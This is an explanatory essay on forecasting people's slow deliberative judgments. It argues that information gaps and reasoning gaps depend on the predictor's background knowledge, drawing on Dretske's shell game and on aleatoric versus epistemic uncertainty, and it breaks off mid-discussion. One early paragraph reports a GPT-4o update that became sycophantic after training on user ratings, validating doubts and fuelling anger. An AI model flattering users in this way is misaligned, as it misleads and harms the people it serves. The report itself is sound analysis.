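# Information gaps, reasoning gaps and what the predictor already knows

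## Slow judgments, fast labels and the two kinds of gap

A slow judgment is what a particular person concludes about a question after extended thinking, research or discussion. Examples include a juror's verdict at the end of a trial, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination and a researcher's opinion of a new paper after a careful reading. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked whether machines could learn to predict slow judgments. They contrasted these with fast judgments, which most people make easily in about 30 seconds or less. They based the distinction on the time spent and the use of outside information, not on the kind of thinking, so a quick burst of arithmetic still counts as fast.

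A machine learning system learns to predict verdicts from examples, so someone has to supply many questions along with their verdicts, which are called labels. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans on the problem, estimates that one slow label could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million labels would keep about 2,500 people busy for a year.

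Experts' judgments remain expensive to collect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Further filtering left 92 comparisons with an estimated agreement of 77%, and the best model tested matched the researchers on 60% of them.

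A fast label is a quick answer to the same question, from the same person or someone else, which a system can use to help predict the slow judgment. Fast labels cost far less, and websites collect huge numbers of them for free whenever people click, share or press "Like". But they are sometimes misleading. A student may like a video lecture after half a minute, then check its sources and find that much of it is false. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a large-scale case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that included, among other changes, a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, even validating doubts and fuelling anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that user ratings had probably amplified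 it because they can favour agreeable answers.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, had a further reason to care about slow judgments. Paul Christiano had proposed a system that picks each action by estimating how highly a person would rate it after long consideration. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains that the person rarely has to rate anything. The rating is hypothetical, so it can assume more reflection, assistants and computing power than anyone would devote to a real decision. A companion essay, Arbital's *Act based agents*, accepts that a person might need days to evaluate a choice that the AI makes in seconds. Such a system can choose well only if it forecasts slow judgments well. Evans and colleagues similarly argued that imitating human decisions is promising only if the system copies considered ones. A machine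 that made thousands of considered judgments a second might exceed human ability while people could still follow what it was doing.

Christiano concedes that his proposal is limited by the weaker of the system and its overseer, because the system acts only when an action looks good to both. More reflection is not always safer, either. A person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and Christiano is more comfortable with what someone would say after a few hours.

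### The Oxford and Ought study

Evans and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and Ought, needed questions on which quick guesses are somewhat informative but improve with more work. They found no existing dataset that paired fast and slow answers from the same person, so they built one around two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for back-of-the-envelope estimates, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg). In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true. The statements came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, whose verdicts served as the correct answers.

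| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Estimating and calculating | Researching a claim and interpreting it |
| Online research | No | Yes, with a search tool on the page |
| Time for fast, medium and slow answers | 15 seconds, then 60 more, then 180 more | 30 seconds, then 90 more, then 360 more |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

The periods ran one after another, so a slow Fermi answer came after at most 4 minutes 15 seconds and a slow Politifact answer after at most 8 minutes. People gave each answer as a probability that the statement was true, and could revise it in the next period. More than 800 volunteers took part, many of them in both tasks. The authors recruited them through social media, looking for people who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

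The system had to predict each person's final judgment. Write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that person *u* gives to question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is 0, 1 or 2 for fast, medium and slow. The system produces an estimate *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2), and its score is the average of (*h* − *ĥ*)² over slow judgments held out of training. The score does not depend on whether the statement is true, so if a person ends up at 60% on a false claim, the correct prediction is 60%.

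The results were disappointing. The researchers warned in their abstract that the dataset "has serious limitations", and they concluded that it was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Fast and slow answers were too similar, partly because nobody had to use the full time, so a "slow" answer to a very easy or very hard question might take less than 30 seconds. Most people answered few questions (the median was five in each task), and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise. On Fermi, the researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate. The dataset also had too few questions for an algorithm to learn from their wording which ones people would find hard.

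The scores show this last weakness. A system that always predicted 50% had an error of 0.137 on Politifact and 0.138 on Fermi. A statistical regression, which had the lowest error of any method when all the slow training labels were available, reduced these to 0.123 and 0.098. It pooled other judgments of the same question and used neither the question's text nor the person's identity, so it would have had no information about a question that nobody had answered yet.

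### A claim about Massachusetts

The project's guiding example came from the 2012 US presidential campaign. Candidate Mitt Romney, a former governor of Massachusetts, told an interviewer that his administration had done more than slow the growth of state government: "we actually cut it." *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, describes a hypothetical person, Alice, assessing this claim. She gives it a probability of 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds and 25% after 540 seconds. After perhaps five days of deliberation and research, she settles on 0%. A second person, Bob, starts at 55%, moves to 70% and stays there. The system's task is to predict Alice's final 0%, and it may use Bob's numbers as clues.

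Jacobson's (2012) PolitiFact article, *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, shows what could take someone from 50% to 0%. Part of the work was looking up yearly spending totals, which a research group in the state supplied. Spending rose about 24%, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002, the last budget before Romney had any influence, to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, the last one he could affect.

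The rating depended on judgment as well as figures. A governor's term does not line up with the state's fiscal years, so Jacobson also compared 2003 with 2006, which gave a rise of 14%. Inflation-adjusted figures from a different organisation showed that spending had fallen by three or four tenths of a percent. Jacobson used unadjusted dollars because Romney had claimed a cut without qualification, and rated the claim False. Someone with the same numbers and a different reading of the word "cut" could have called it barely true.

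### Information gaps and reasoning gaps

Suppose a system has to predict Alice's final answer from Romney's sentence. Alice is the judge, the person whose slow judgment the system must predict. The system is the predictor, a term that includes any facts it retained from training. The input is whatever the predictor receives when it makes a prediction, which here is only the text of the question. Background knowledge is everything a person or a model has learned before seeing the question.

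An information gap is the part of the predictor's error that no amount of thinking can remove, because a needed fact is in neither the input nor the predictor's background knowledge. A clear candidate is the headline "San Juan city council votes unanimously to impeach Trump-hating mayor", from the code page for the 2018 study *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A predictor with no record of such a vote can infer something from the headline's style, but it cannot work out from the words what the council did, so it cannot be sure what a judge who checks will conclude.

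A reasoning gap is the part of the error that more thinking would remove without any new facts. For example, one Fermi question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Anyone who knows how a clock works can derive the angle, which is 142.5 degrees, so the product is under 15 million only if Moscow has fewer than about 105,000 people. A predictor that stores even a rough figure for Moscow's population has all the facts it needs. If it fails to predict that a careful judge will answer "no", that is because it hasn't done the calculation.

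Romney's claim involves both an information gap and a reasoning gap. Without the spending totals, a predictor has an information gap. Even with the judge's evidence (the sources and notes the judge gathered, without the verdict), it still has to work out which yardstick the judge would think fair. Such mixtures are normal. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places tasks on a continuum between retrieving knowledge and reasoning with it, on the grounds that most tasks require some of each.

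*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for small language models. Lee and colleagues had models continue several times from the same point in a half-finished problem. They classed the obstacle as an execution bottleneck, which further reasoning might overcome, if at least one continuation reached the right answer, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none did. At knowledge bottlenecks, prompts to double-check the work helped modestly, while relevant outside information helped much more. The test concerns a model's own answers, not its forecasts of a person, and a run of failures does not prove that the next attempt would fail too. Still, Lee and colleagues defined both bottlenecks for a particular model at a particular point in its work, and smaller models ran into knowledge bottlenecks more often.

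### Why the pilot does not measure the gaps

The Fermi task forbade research, while the Politifact task invited it. Evans's slides report accuracies from a pilot with 500 questions per task, about half of them true. Between the quickest and slowest judgments, the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 79% on Fermi and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. The two tasks may not separate reasoning gaps from information gaps neatly, so the gains of 20 and 9 points are not necessarily the separate contributions of thinking and research.

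The timings alone rule that out. Fermi answers came within 5 seconds at the quickest and 320 at the slowest, and Politifact answers within 20 and 540. Participants also used much less time than they had, so many of the "slowest" Politifact answers may reflect little research. The gain on Politifact also disappears when measured by squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Squared error tended to fall with time on Fermi but rise on Politifact, because people were right somewhat more often but sure of themselves much more often.

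The Fermi participants may also have done some research. The pilot recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Evans and colleagues later wrote that they had found it hard to design incentives there that would get people to make an honest effort without looking up the Fermi answers. They used volunteers for the main study. Some of the 20-point gain could therefore have come from research.

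Even with perfect data, the accuracies would not measure either gap. They compare people's judgments with the truth, whereas both gaps concern a predictor's error about a person. We could know how much Alice gained from an afternoon of searching without knowing how much of what she learned a particular predictor lacks.

### From 2018 predictors to pretrained models

The distinction hardly mattered for the systems of 2018, because they had almost no knowledge of the world. Most of them looked for patterns in who had answered what, much as a film service guesses a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. They had no facts about Massachusetts and no way to reason about them. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but found it difficult to train them on such a small dataset without overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the examples instead of a general pattern.

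They wrote that without "substantial pre-training", algorithms would struggle to generalise from the text of a question. They suggested that a strong language and reasoning model able to predict the truth could improve the forecasts, although even their "Clairvoyant" baselines, which had the right answers, still had considerable error. More cautiously, they suggested that future studies might choose a task for which pretrained language models were already useful, such as one close to sentiment analysis (telling whether a text is positive or negative), instead of asking whether statements were true.

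Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of making a modern language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model consists of layers of simple connected units, and that training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. Later training shapes how the model behaves. Anthropic, for example, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial further training to make it an effective assistant.

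A model learns many facts by predicting text about the world and stores them in its weights. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context resembling its training text. A recall failure occurs when the model has encoded a fact but does not give it in answer to a question that calls for it.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no training text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for that model, which was released in September 2026. A model answers closed-book when it works without search, documents or other tools. It can still think, which means producing intermediate text or computation before the final answer.

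*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models available by early 2025 on thousands of PolitiFact claims, along with the name of whoever had made each one. When the standard models rated claims on PolitiFact's full six-point scale without looking anything up, they scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-3, which also looked nothing up, reached nearly 70% once the six ratings were reduced to true or false. The people in the 2017 pilot had Google and up to nine minutes, and reached 65%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the claims were different and a score on true-or-false questions depends on how many of them are false.

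Jacobson published the Massachusetts figures in May 2012, more than eleven years before the earliest of those cutoffs. They may have been in a model's training data, perhaps along with the verdict. Alice would need to search for them, and the 2018 algorithms had no way to get them. If a pretrained model can recall the figures, does Romney's sentence still have an information gap, or did the gap only ever depend on who was predicting?

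## Why the boundary moves with background knowledge

Romney's sentence has an information gap for some predictors and not for others. We can test for one by imagining a tireless thinker who makes no mistakes in calculation and can follow any chain of inference to its end. This thinker has the predictor's input and the predictor's background knowledge, K, but may not look anything up. The information gap is the error the thinker would still make in predicting what the judge will eventually conclude, and any further error by the real predictor is a reasoning gap. If the thinker could work out the judge's conclusion, there is no information gap, and all of the real predictor's error is a reasoning gap.

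The test has no answer until someone specifies what is in K. One of the sample Fermi questions in Evans's slides is whether the production budget of the film *The Force Awakens* in millions, minus the value in cents of three dimes and two pennies, minus the top speed of a horsefly, is less than 1,343. The coins are worth 32 cents and a fly's speed can't be negative, so the statement is true of any film that cost less than $1,375 million. A thinker with a rough idea of what films cost can therefore answer without looking up the budget, even if its knowledge stops years before the film came out in 2015. A thinker that understands coins and subtraction but knows nothing about the film business can't.

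If a predictor has that rough idea and still fails to forecast a careful judge's "yes", it has a reasoning gap. If it lacks the idea, the same failure is an information gap. The question is worded the same way in both cases, and the names in it are a poor guide to the facts needed to answer it.

### Dretske's shell game

Philosophers were working on this dependence long before there were language models. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, condensed a theory that he had published as a book two years earlier. He wanted to know what a signal, such as a gauge reading or a track in the snow, can teach someone about the thing it came from. His definition has two conditions. A signal *r* carries the information that a source *s* has the property *F* when

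P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes this certain. The second condition excludes anything the receiver could have been sure of without looking at the gauge.

Dretske illustrates *k* with a chess game. Suppose a player learns that the opponent's knight has not moved to a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have reached, the player can work out where it went. A player without that knowledge learns only that the knight did not move to that one square.

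The 1981 book has a fuller example, with numbers. A peanut lies under one of four shells. One player has already turned over shells 1 and 2 and found nothing. A newcomer joins in, and nobody mentions the two empty shells. Together they turn over shell 3, which is also empty. Dretske measures what each of them learns in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

| | First player | Newcomer |
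|---|---|---|
| Possible places before shell 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Possible places after shell 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gained | log₂(2/1) = 1 bit | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits |
| Information still missing | none | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |

Both players see the same empty shell, but only the first player can now locate the peanut. The newcomer still lacks 1.58 bits of information, which no amount of thinking could supply, so this is purely an information gap. If the first player failed to name shell 4 because of distraction, that would be a reasoning gap, which a moment's thought would close.

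For someone who watched the peanut go under shell 4, shell 3 carries no information about where the peanut is, because *k* alone settles it. A language model that has memorised a fact-checker's ruling is in the same position when asked to predict that ruling.

Dretske called the reference to *k* a minor concession to ordinary ways of talking and denied that it made information subjective. Once *k* is fixed, what a signal carries depends on lawful connections between the signal and its source, and people can be wrong about it. He also thought *k* could eventually be eliminated, because whatever a receiver knows came from earlier signals, which one could trace back to a signal that required no prior knowledge. Scarantino replies in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that nobody seems to have worked this out in any detail. Another standard complaint is that Dretske's theory is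 circular, since he hoped to explain knowledge in terms of information but used knowledge to define information. Circularity is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but not for the tireless-thinker test, which needs a body of facts to start from and isn't meant to explain what knowing is.

The demand for certainty is more troublesome here. Dretske based it on what he called the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy should carry everything the original did. If 90% reliability were enough, a chain of links that are each 91% reliable could fall below that threshold, and the information would disappear although no single link lost it. Facts reach a language model through such a chain. The Massachusetts spending totals went from the state's accounts to a research foundation, then to Jacobson's article, and then perhaps through various copies and summaries into a model's weights.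 Hardly anything a model retains would count as information by Dretske's standard.

Scarantino drops the demand for certainty. A signal carries information about something whenever it changes that thing's probability, relative to some background data. The newcomer therefore learns something about shell 4, because its chance of hiding the peanut rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This version suits the forecasting of judgments much better, because a forecast can improve gradually without becoming certain. Scarantino also speaks of background *data* instead of background knowledge, because the propositions may be ones that nobody knows. This distinction will matter later for facts stored in weights.

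Counting earlier observations as part of the signal removes *k*, but it moves the relativity into the signal. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post from The Informational Turn, suggests this approach. The opening of shells 1, 2 and 3, taken together, shows where the peanut is, so we don't need to mention anyone's knowledge. This also works for a language model if we count its whole training text as input. But the two players have then received different signals, and two models with different training texts have received different inputs, even when both are given the same question.

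The post also points out that Dretske's definition leaves out thinking. A truth of logic or mathematics has a probability of 1 whatever anyone knows, so under this definition no signal can carry it, and someone who has done a calculation is not distinguished from someone who has yet to start. The Informational Turn proposes adding a requirement that the receiver be able to infer the conclusion from *r* and *k*. This comes close to the tireless-thinker test. The tireless thinker can reach whatever *r* and *k* jointly imply, and a reasoning gap is the difference between that and what the actual receiver has inferred.

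### Three predictors, one sentence

Suppose three predictors must forecast Alice's final answer about Romney's claim. Each gets the sentence, Romney's name and the date of the interview, 2012. In Evans's illustration, Alice ends at 0%, and we can assume she finds figures like Jacobson's along the way.

The earliest predictor's K contains only the Politifact labels from the 2018 study, a table of probabilities with about 1,800 statements attached. With unlimited time to reason, the predictor could find every pattern in the table, including which words tend to go with low ratings, but it could not learn what a governor is or what Massachusetts spent. If other people had already judged Romney's sentence, it could use their answers. Otherwise, it would do best to guess something near the average. Nearly all of its error would be an information gap, and a far wider one than the phrase "needs to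 look up the budget" suggests, because the predictor also lacks most of the English language.

A language model whose training text ends in December 2002, shortly before Romney took office, may have seen decades of state budgets and may know that Democrats dominated the state's legislature. From the input, it can learn that Romney did serve and was boasting about it ten years later. With enough reasoning, it could build a decent case against the claim, because spending in unadjusted dollars usually rises and a hostile legislature can undo a governor's cuts. Jacobson quotes Fred Bayles, a Boston University specialist, who said that the Democrats had veto-proof majorities and rewrote Romney's budgets to suit themselves.

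The case would fall short of proof, because the totals that Alice will look up did not exist yet. Extrapolating would also have been unsafe. In fiscal 2003, the first year Romney had any influence over, spending fell by about 1%, to $22.25 billion. It rose back to $22.49 billion the next year and then climbed steeply. Extra facts help a reasoner with unlimited time to think on average, but not necessarily on every question. A model whose text ran a year or so longer might have seen the early dip but not the later rise, and so made a worse forecast than the model whose text stopped in 2002.

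A model trained on recent web text may have learned all the yearly totals, along with the other things a careful judge would consider. One is spending as a share of all the income earned in the state, which rose by 0.13 percentage points over the five years. Another, which Jacobson also weighed, is whether a governor deserves credit for a budget that the legislature wrote. With these facts in K, the tireless thinker can work through the claim much as Alice would. Its remaining uncertainty is about Alice herself, for instance how lenient she is with politicians. If the real model does worse than the tireless thinker, the cause is a reasoning gap or a recall failure.

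All of this holds for only one wording of the claim, because the gap depends on the input as well as on K. The announcement of the 2018 study by FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, shortened Romney's claim to "we cut the rate of growth in government", which is weaker than what he said. To assess the shortened claim, Alice would have to compare the growth of spending under Romney with its growth before him, but Jacobson's figures begin in fiscal 2002. A model that had stored every number in the article and no others would have the figures for the original sentence but not for the shortened one.

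### The argument for relativity

The case can be put as a short argument.

1. A predictor's information gap is the error that a tireless thinker would still make with that predictor's input and that predictor's K.
2. On some questions, the size of this error depends on whether K contains or implies a particular fact.
3. Predictors differ in whether their K contains or implies such facts.
4. So a question put to one judge can leave an information gap for one predictor and none for another.

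If this is right, a question has an information gap only relative to a particular judge, input and K. Each premise is open to challenge.

#### Why not fix K for everybody?

Under Premise 1, K can differ between predictors. We could instead use the same K for every predictor, such as what an ordinary adult knows. Romney's claim would then always have an information gap, because few adults know the Massachusetts budget, and finding the angle between the hands of a clock would always be a matter of reasoning.

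Evans's slides divide the two tasks in roughly this way, with Fermi as the thinking task and Politifact as the research task. The labels were useful for running the study because anyone planning such a study has to decide which participants need a search engine.

But the labels describe the judge's work, and they are an unreliable guide to what a predictor can do. They would lead us to expect a model to fail on Romney's claim even if it can reproduce the budget totals, and to expect the labels-only predictor to handle the clock question, although nothing in its training covers clocks. The labels aren't reliable for people either. Jacobson consulted Andrew Bagley, the research director of the foundation that supplied the figures, who may well have known without looking that spending had gone up.

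Using a fixed K for background knowledge lets us compare gaps with each other, but to work out how much of a gap remains for a particular predictor, we also need to know what that predictor already knows.

#### If the facts are settled, what is missing?

A more technical objection to premise 2 is that the statement itself determines Alice's judgment. Given what Massachusetts spent and how Alice does her research, her final answer to Romney's sentence is one particular number. Evans's slides denote it *h*\*(*x*), a function of the statement *x*. A big enough lookup table from statements to Alice's verdicts would predict her perfectly from the text alone, so, according to the objection, the text can't be missing anything.

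A function can exist even if the predictor has no way to tell which function it is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The answer is settled (it means head), but someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure about it as about a coin toss, and thinking harder won't help.

The function *f*(*q*, *w*) gives the judgment Alice would reach on question *q* if the world were *w*. The objection is right that this is a constant for the actual world, but K rules out only some possible worlds, and *f*(*q*, *w*) may differ across those that remain. Suppose the model from December 2002 has reason to assign an 80% chance to a history in which spending rises and Alice ends at 0%, and a 20% chance to one in which spending falls and she ends at 90%. The forecast that minimizes its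 expected squared error is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 90% = 18%. The tireless thinker would also arrive at 18%, and further thinking wouldn't change that forecast.

Dretske's definition has a related problem. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, and since they could hardly have been two different things, the probability that they are identical is 1. By his definition, then, no signal can carry the information that they are identical, although people had to discover it. The Informational Turn addresses this by considering what a receiver can derive from the information it has, as does the tireless-thinker test.

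The objection is right that a predictor can learn a settled fact once and keep using it. The Massachusetts total for 2007 will be the same in every year's training text, unlike the next throw of a die, which nobody can store in advance. The lookup table is therefore an exaggerated but fair picture of one thing that pretraining does. But filling in the table adds facts to K, which premise 2 already allows to change the gap, and this doesn't help a predictor that has to answer with its current K.

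The table also wouldn't work at all for some questions. The right verdict on "The governor cut spending last year" depends on the year and the state. If the input doesn't include a date and a place, no function of the text alone gives Alice's answer.

#### Does a model possess what is in its weights?

Premise 3 assumes that a fact stored in a model's weights belongs to its K. Someone might object that a model may be more like a library, which contains the Massachusetts budget but doesn't know it. Recall would then be a kind of looking up, and the model that produces the right totals would be doing research after all, using its own weights as the source.

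Philosophers of mind have argued about a similar case. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down whatever he needs to remember, then sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory, because the notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in hers. Their argument depends partly on Otto always having the notebook with him, finding things in it easily and trusting what he finds. They are less sure that he must also have endorsed the entry in the past.

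Weights meet some of these standards well and others badly. They are always present, more reliably than any notebook, but the model sometimes fails to recall what they store. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to have endorsed its training text.

Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a mind's close connection with a tool doesn't make the tool part of the mind. They add that the marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on a meaning, whereas thoughts have their content by nature. The point about tools favours counting the weights, because a model doesn't consult its weights as Otto consults his notebook; without them there would be no model. But the point about meaning could count against them, since a strict critic might hold that weights contain no facts, only tendencies to produce certain strings of text.

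The argument for relativity doesn't depend on whether a model believes the facts it can produce. The tireless-thinker test concerns which predictions can be reached without new input, and Scarantino's background data need not be anything that anyone knows or believes. If a model gives the 2007 total correctly with its search tools switched off, and its forecast of Alice would be worse without that total, then the total is part of the K from which it is predicting. Facts that are in the weights but that the model fails to produce are a complication, but they are no reason to treat the facts it does produce as missing.

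Otto's notebook is more useful for asking where a predictor ends. Suppose a model has a search engine permanently attached. Someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers could count the web as part of the model's background knowledge and find very few information gaps, while a critic would count each search result as new input and find many more. Neither is wrong about the facts, as long as each says what the predictor includes. Treating search results as input is more practical because we can then see from the gap what the search engine contributes.

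#### Facts that no predictor has

Premise 3 is true of budget totals, but some facts are unavailable to every predictor. Jacobson asked Romney's campaign about the claim and got no reply, so he could not be sure which measure of spending Romney meant. If Alice's verdict depended on that, no amount of web text would help a predictor. The same is true of a remark that a friend makes to her over dinner during her five days of research. And no predictor built in 2002 could have had access to the budget for 2007.

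For questions like these, the argument fails. Every available predictor has an information gap, so someone choosing between models can treat the gap as a property of the question. The definition is still relative, because a campaign aide who had picked the measure would have no such gap. But this makes no practical difference, since nobody can put the aide's memory into a model.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because it depends on the date. The 2007 budget was in the future for everyone in 2002, but it had been public for years by the time Romney gave his interview. The exception is also seldom total. A predictor that had studied how Massachusetts spending changed under earlier governors could have estimated the 2007 figure more precisely than one that had not. So predictors can differ in how much they are missing even about the future, and the only information they must all be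 missing is what no present evidence bears on.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have had much the same argument in different terms. They call uncertainty *aleatoric* (from the Latin for dice) when it comes from randomness and nothing can reduce it, and *epistemic* (from the Greek for knowledge) when it comes from ignorance and more information would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the coin toss as an example of the first and "kichwa" as an example of the second.

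They then admit that "reducible" is less clear-cut than it seems. In one of their examples, a learner sorts points into two classes using a single measurement. Where the classes overlap, even the best possible rule can't classify points with certainty. When the learner also sees a second measurement for each point, the classes no longer overlap, and the uncertainty that had looked like pure randomness goes away, although nothing else has changed.

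Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. They cite a 2009 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen for the view that the classification is mostly a convenient way for modellers to communicate. A source of uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model of a situation and epistemic in another, so the distinction is clear only once someone has chosen a model.

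Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could reduce. For a language model, an experiment might be fetching a document or asking the user what a question means. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on which experiments are possible. They criticise an earlier study for classing the uncertainty caused by ambiguous questions as aleatoric, and so irreducible, while also recommending that the model reduce it by asking the user for clarification.

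Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a stricter definition. They define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(*Y* | *x*), the spread in the outcome *Y* among cases that share the input *x*, and call all other uncertainty epistemic. If we record nothing about how someone throws a fair die, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric, but none of it would be if we could measure the die's starting position and every later movement. The die is the same in both cases, so Gruber and colleagues conclude that we can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty only for a given model and given data.

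Their definition also helps explain the objection from settled facts. Let *Y* be Alice's verdict and *x* the exact text of Romney's sentence. If the world and Alice's habits are fixed, there is only one verdict, so the spread is zero and all the predictor's uncertainty is epistemic. Now let *x* be a coarser description, such as "a politician boasts of cutting spending". Many statements fit it and Alice would give them different verdicts, so the spread is positive. The predictor's ignorance of the Massachusetts budget moves from one category to the other only because we described the input differently.

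Information gaps are not the same as aleatoric uncertainty, even though thinking can't reduce either, and reasoning gaps are not the same as epistemic uncertainty, even though both can be reduced. Information gaps include the textbook cases of both kinds of uncertainty: the meaning of "kichwa" for a non-speaker, which is epistemic, and tomorrow's coin toss, which is aleatoric. The clock angle, for a predictor that hasn't yet worked it out, has no obvious place in either category. Discussions of epistemic uncertainty are mostly about adding data, features or better models, none of which the clock problem needs. It would count as epistemic under the definition that Gruber and colleagues use, but only because that definition covers everything that isn't aleatoric, including the missing budget totals.

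One of the two distinctions separates what further information could fix from what it couldn't. The other separates what requires further information from what thought alone could supply. Both can be drawn only after someone specifies the set-up.

Experience in machine learning suggests that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is useful even though it shifts with the set-up. A researcher who can get only a limited number of examples labelled has to choose which ones. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which picking the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty worked better than picking at random, while examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Both quantities were relative to the model in training, which suited a decision about that model, but they could mislead if applied to a different one.

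### What kind of relativity survives

Information gaps are relative in roughly the sense Dretske had in mind. They depend on a judge, an input and a K, but once these are fixed, they don't depend on anyone's opinion, so the newcomer to the shell game is 1.58 bits short whatever anyone thinks. Two people who disagree about whether Romney's claim has an information gap for a particular model working closed-book disagree about what its weights contain, which they can test. If they haven't specified a predictor, they may simply be thinking of different ones.

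Whether a predictor needs research to answer a question can therefore also change over time. The predictors of 2018 needed it for Romney's claim, but a model that can recall the totals does not, even though Alice would still have to look them up.

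## Measuring the two gaps for a given predictor

To compare the two gaps for a particular model, we need a unit that counts both thinking and looking things up. The bits of Dretske's shell game are the obvious candidate. They come from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, in which the uncertainty that remains about an outcome *Y* for someone who has seen *X* is the conditional entropy

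*H*(*Y* | *X*) = average of log₂ 1/*P*(*Y* | *X*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and anything that *X* settles has an entropy of 0.

Shannon's measure works well for information gaps but, like Dretske's definition, does not account for reasoning gaps. For anyone who knows how clocks work, the entropy of the angle between the hands at 1:45 is 0 both before and after calculating the angle.

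The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the number of bits by which *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. By the data processing inequality, *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*) for every function *t*. Thinking about *X* without looking anything up amounts to applying a function to it, so by this measure thinking never helps. But the formulas use the correct conditional probabilities, however long those would take to work out, and only an idealized predictor with unlimited computation has them from the start.

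### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers of logic ran into the same problem. In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out no possibility that its premises left open, so by their measure every proof in mathematics yields 0 bits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014), they called what people learn from a proof psychological information and left it outside their theory.

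The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka thought this was a scandal. In *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) quote his 1973 complaint that any clever freshman could ask what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave us nothing new. They also discuss the usual defences, including Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a suitable notation would let us see by inspection what follows from what. Truth tables come close to this for sentences built from "and", "or" and "not", because they list every combination of truth and falsehood. But no mechanical procedure can always tell whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". Hintikka objected that "measures of information which are not effectively calculable are well-nigh absurd", since we want such a measure partly to take stock of what we know.

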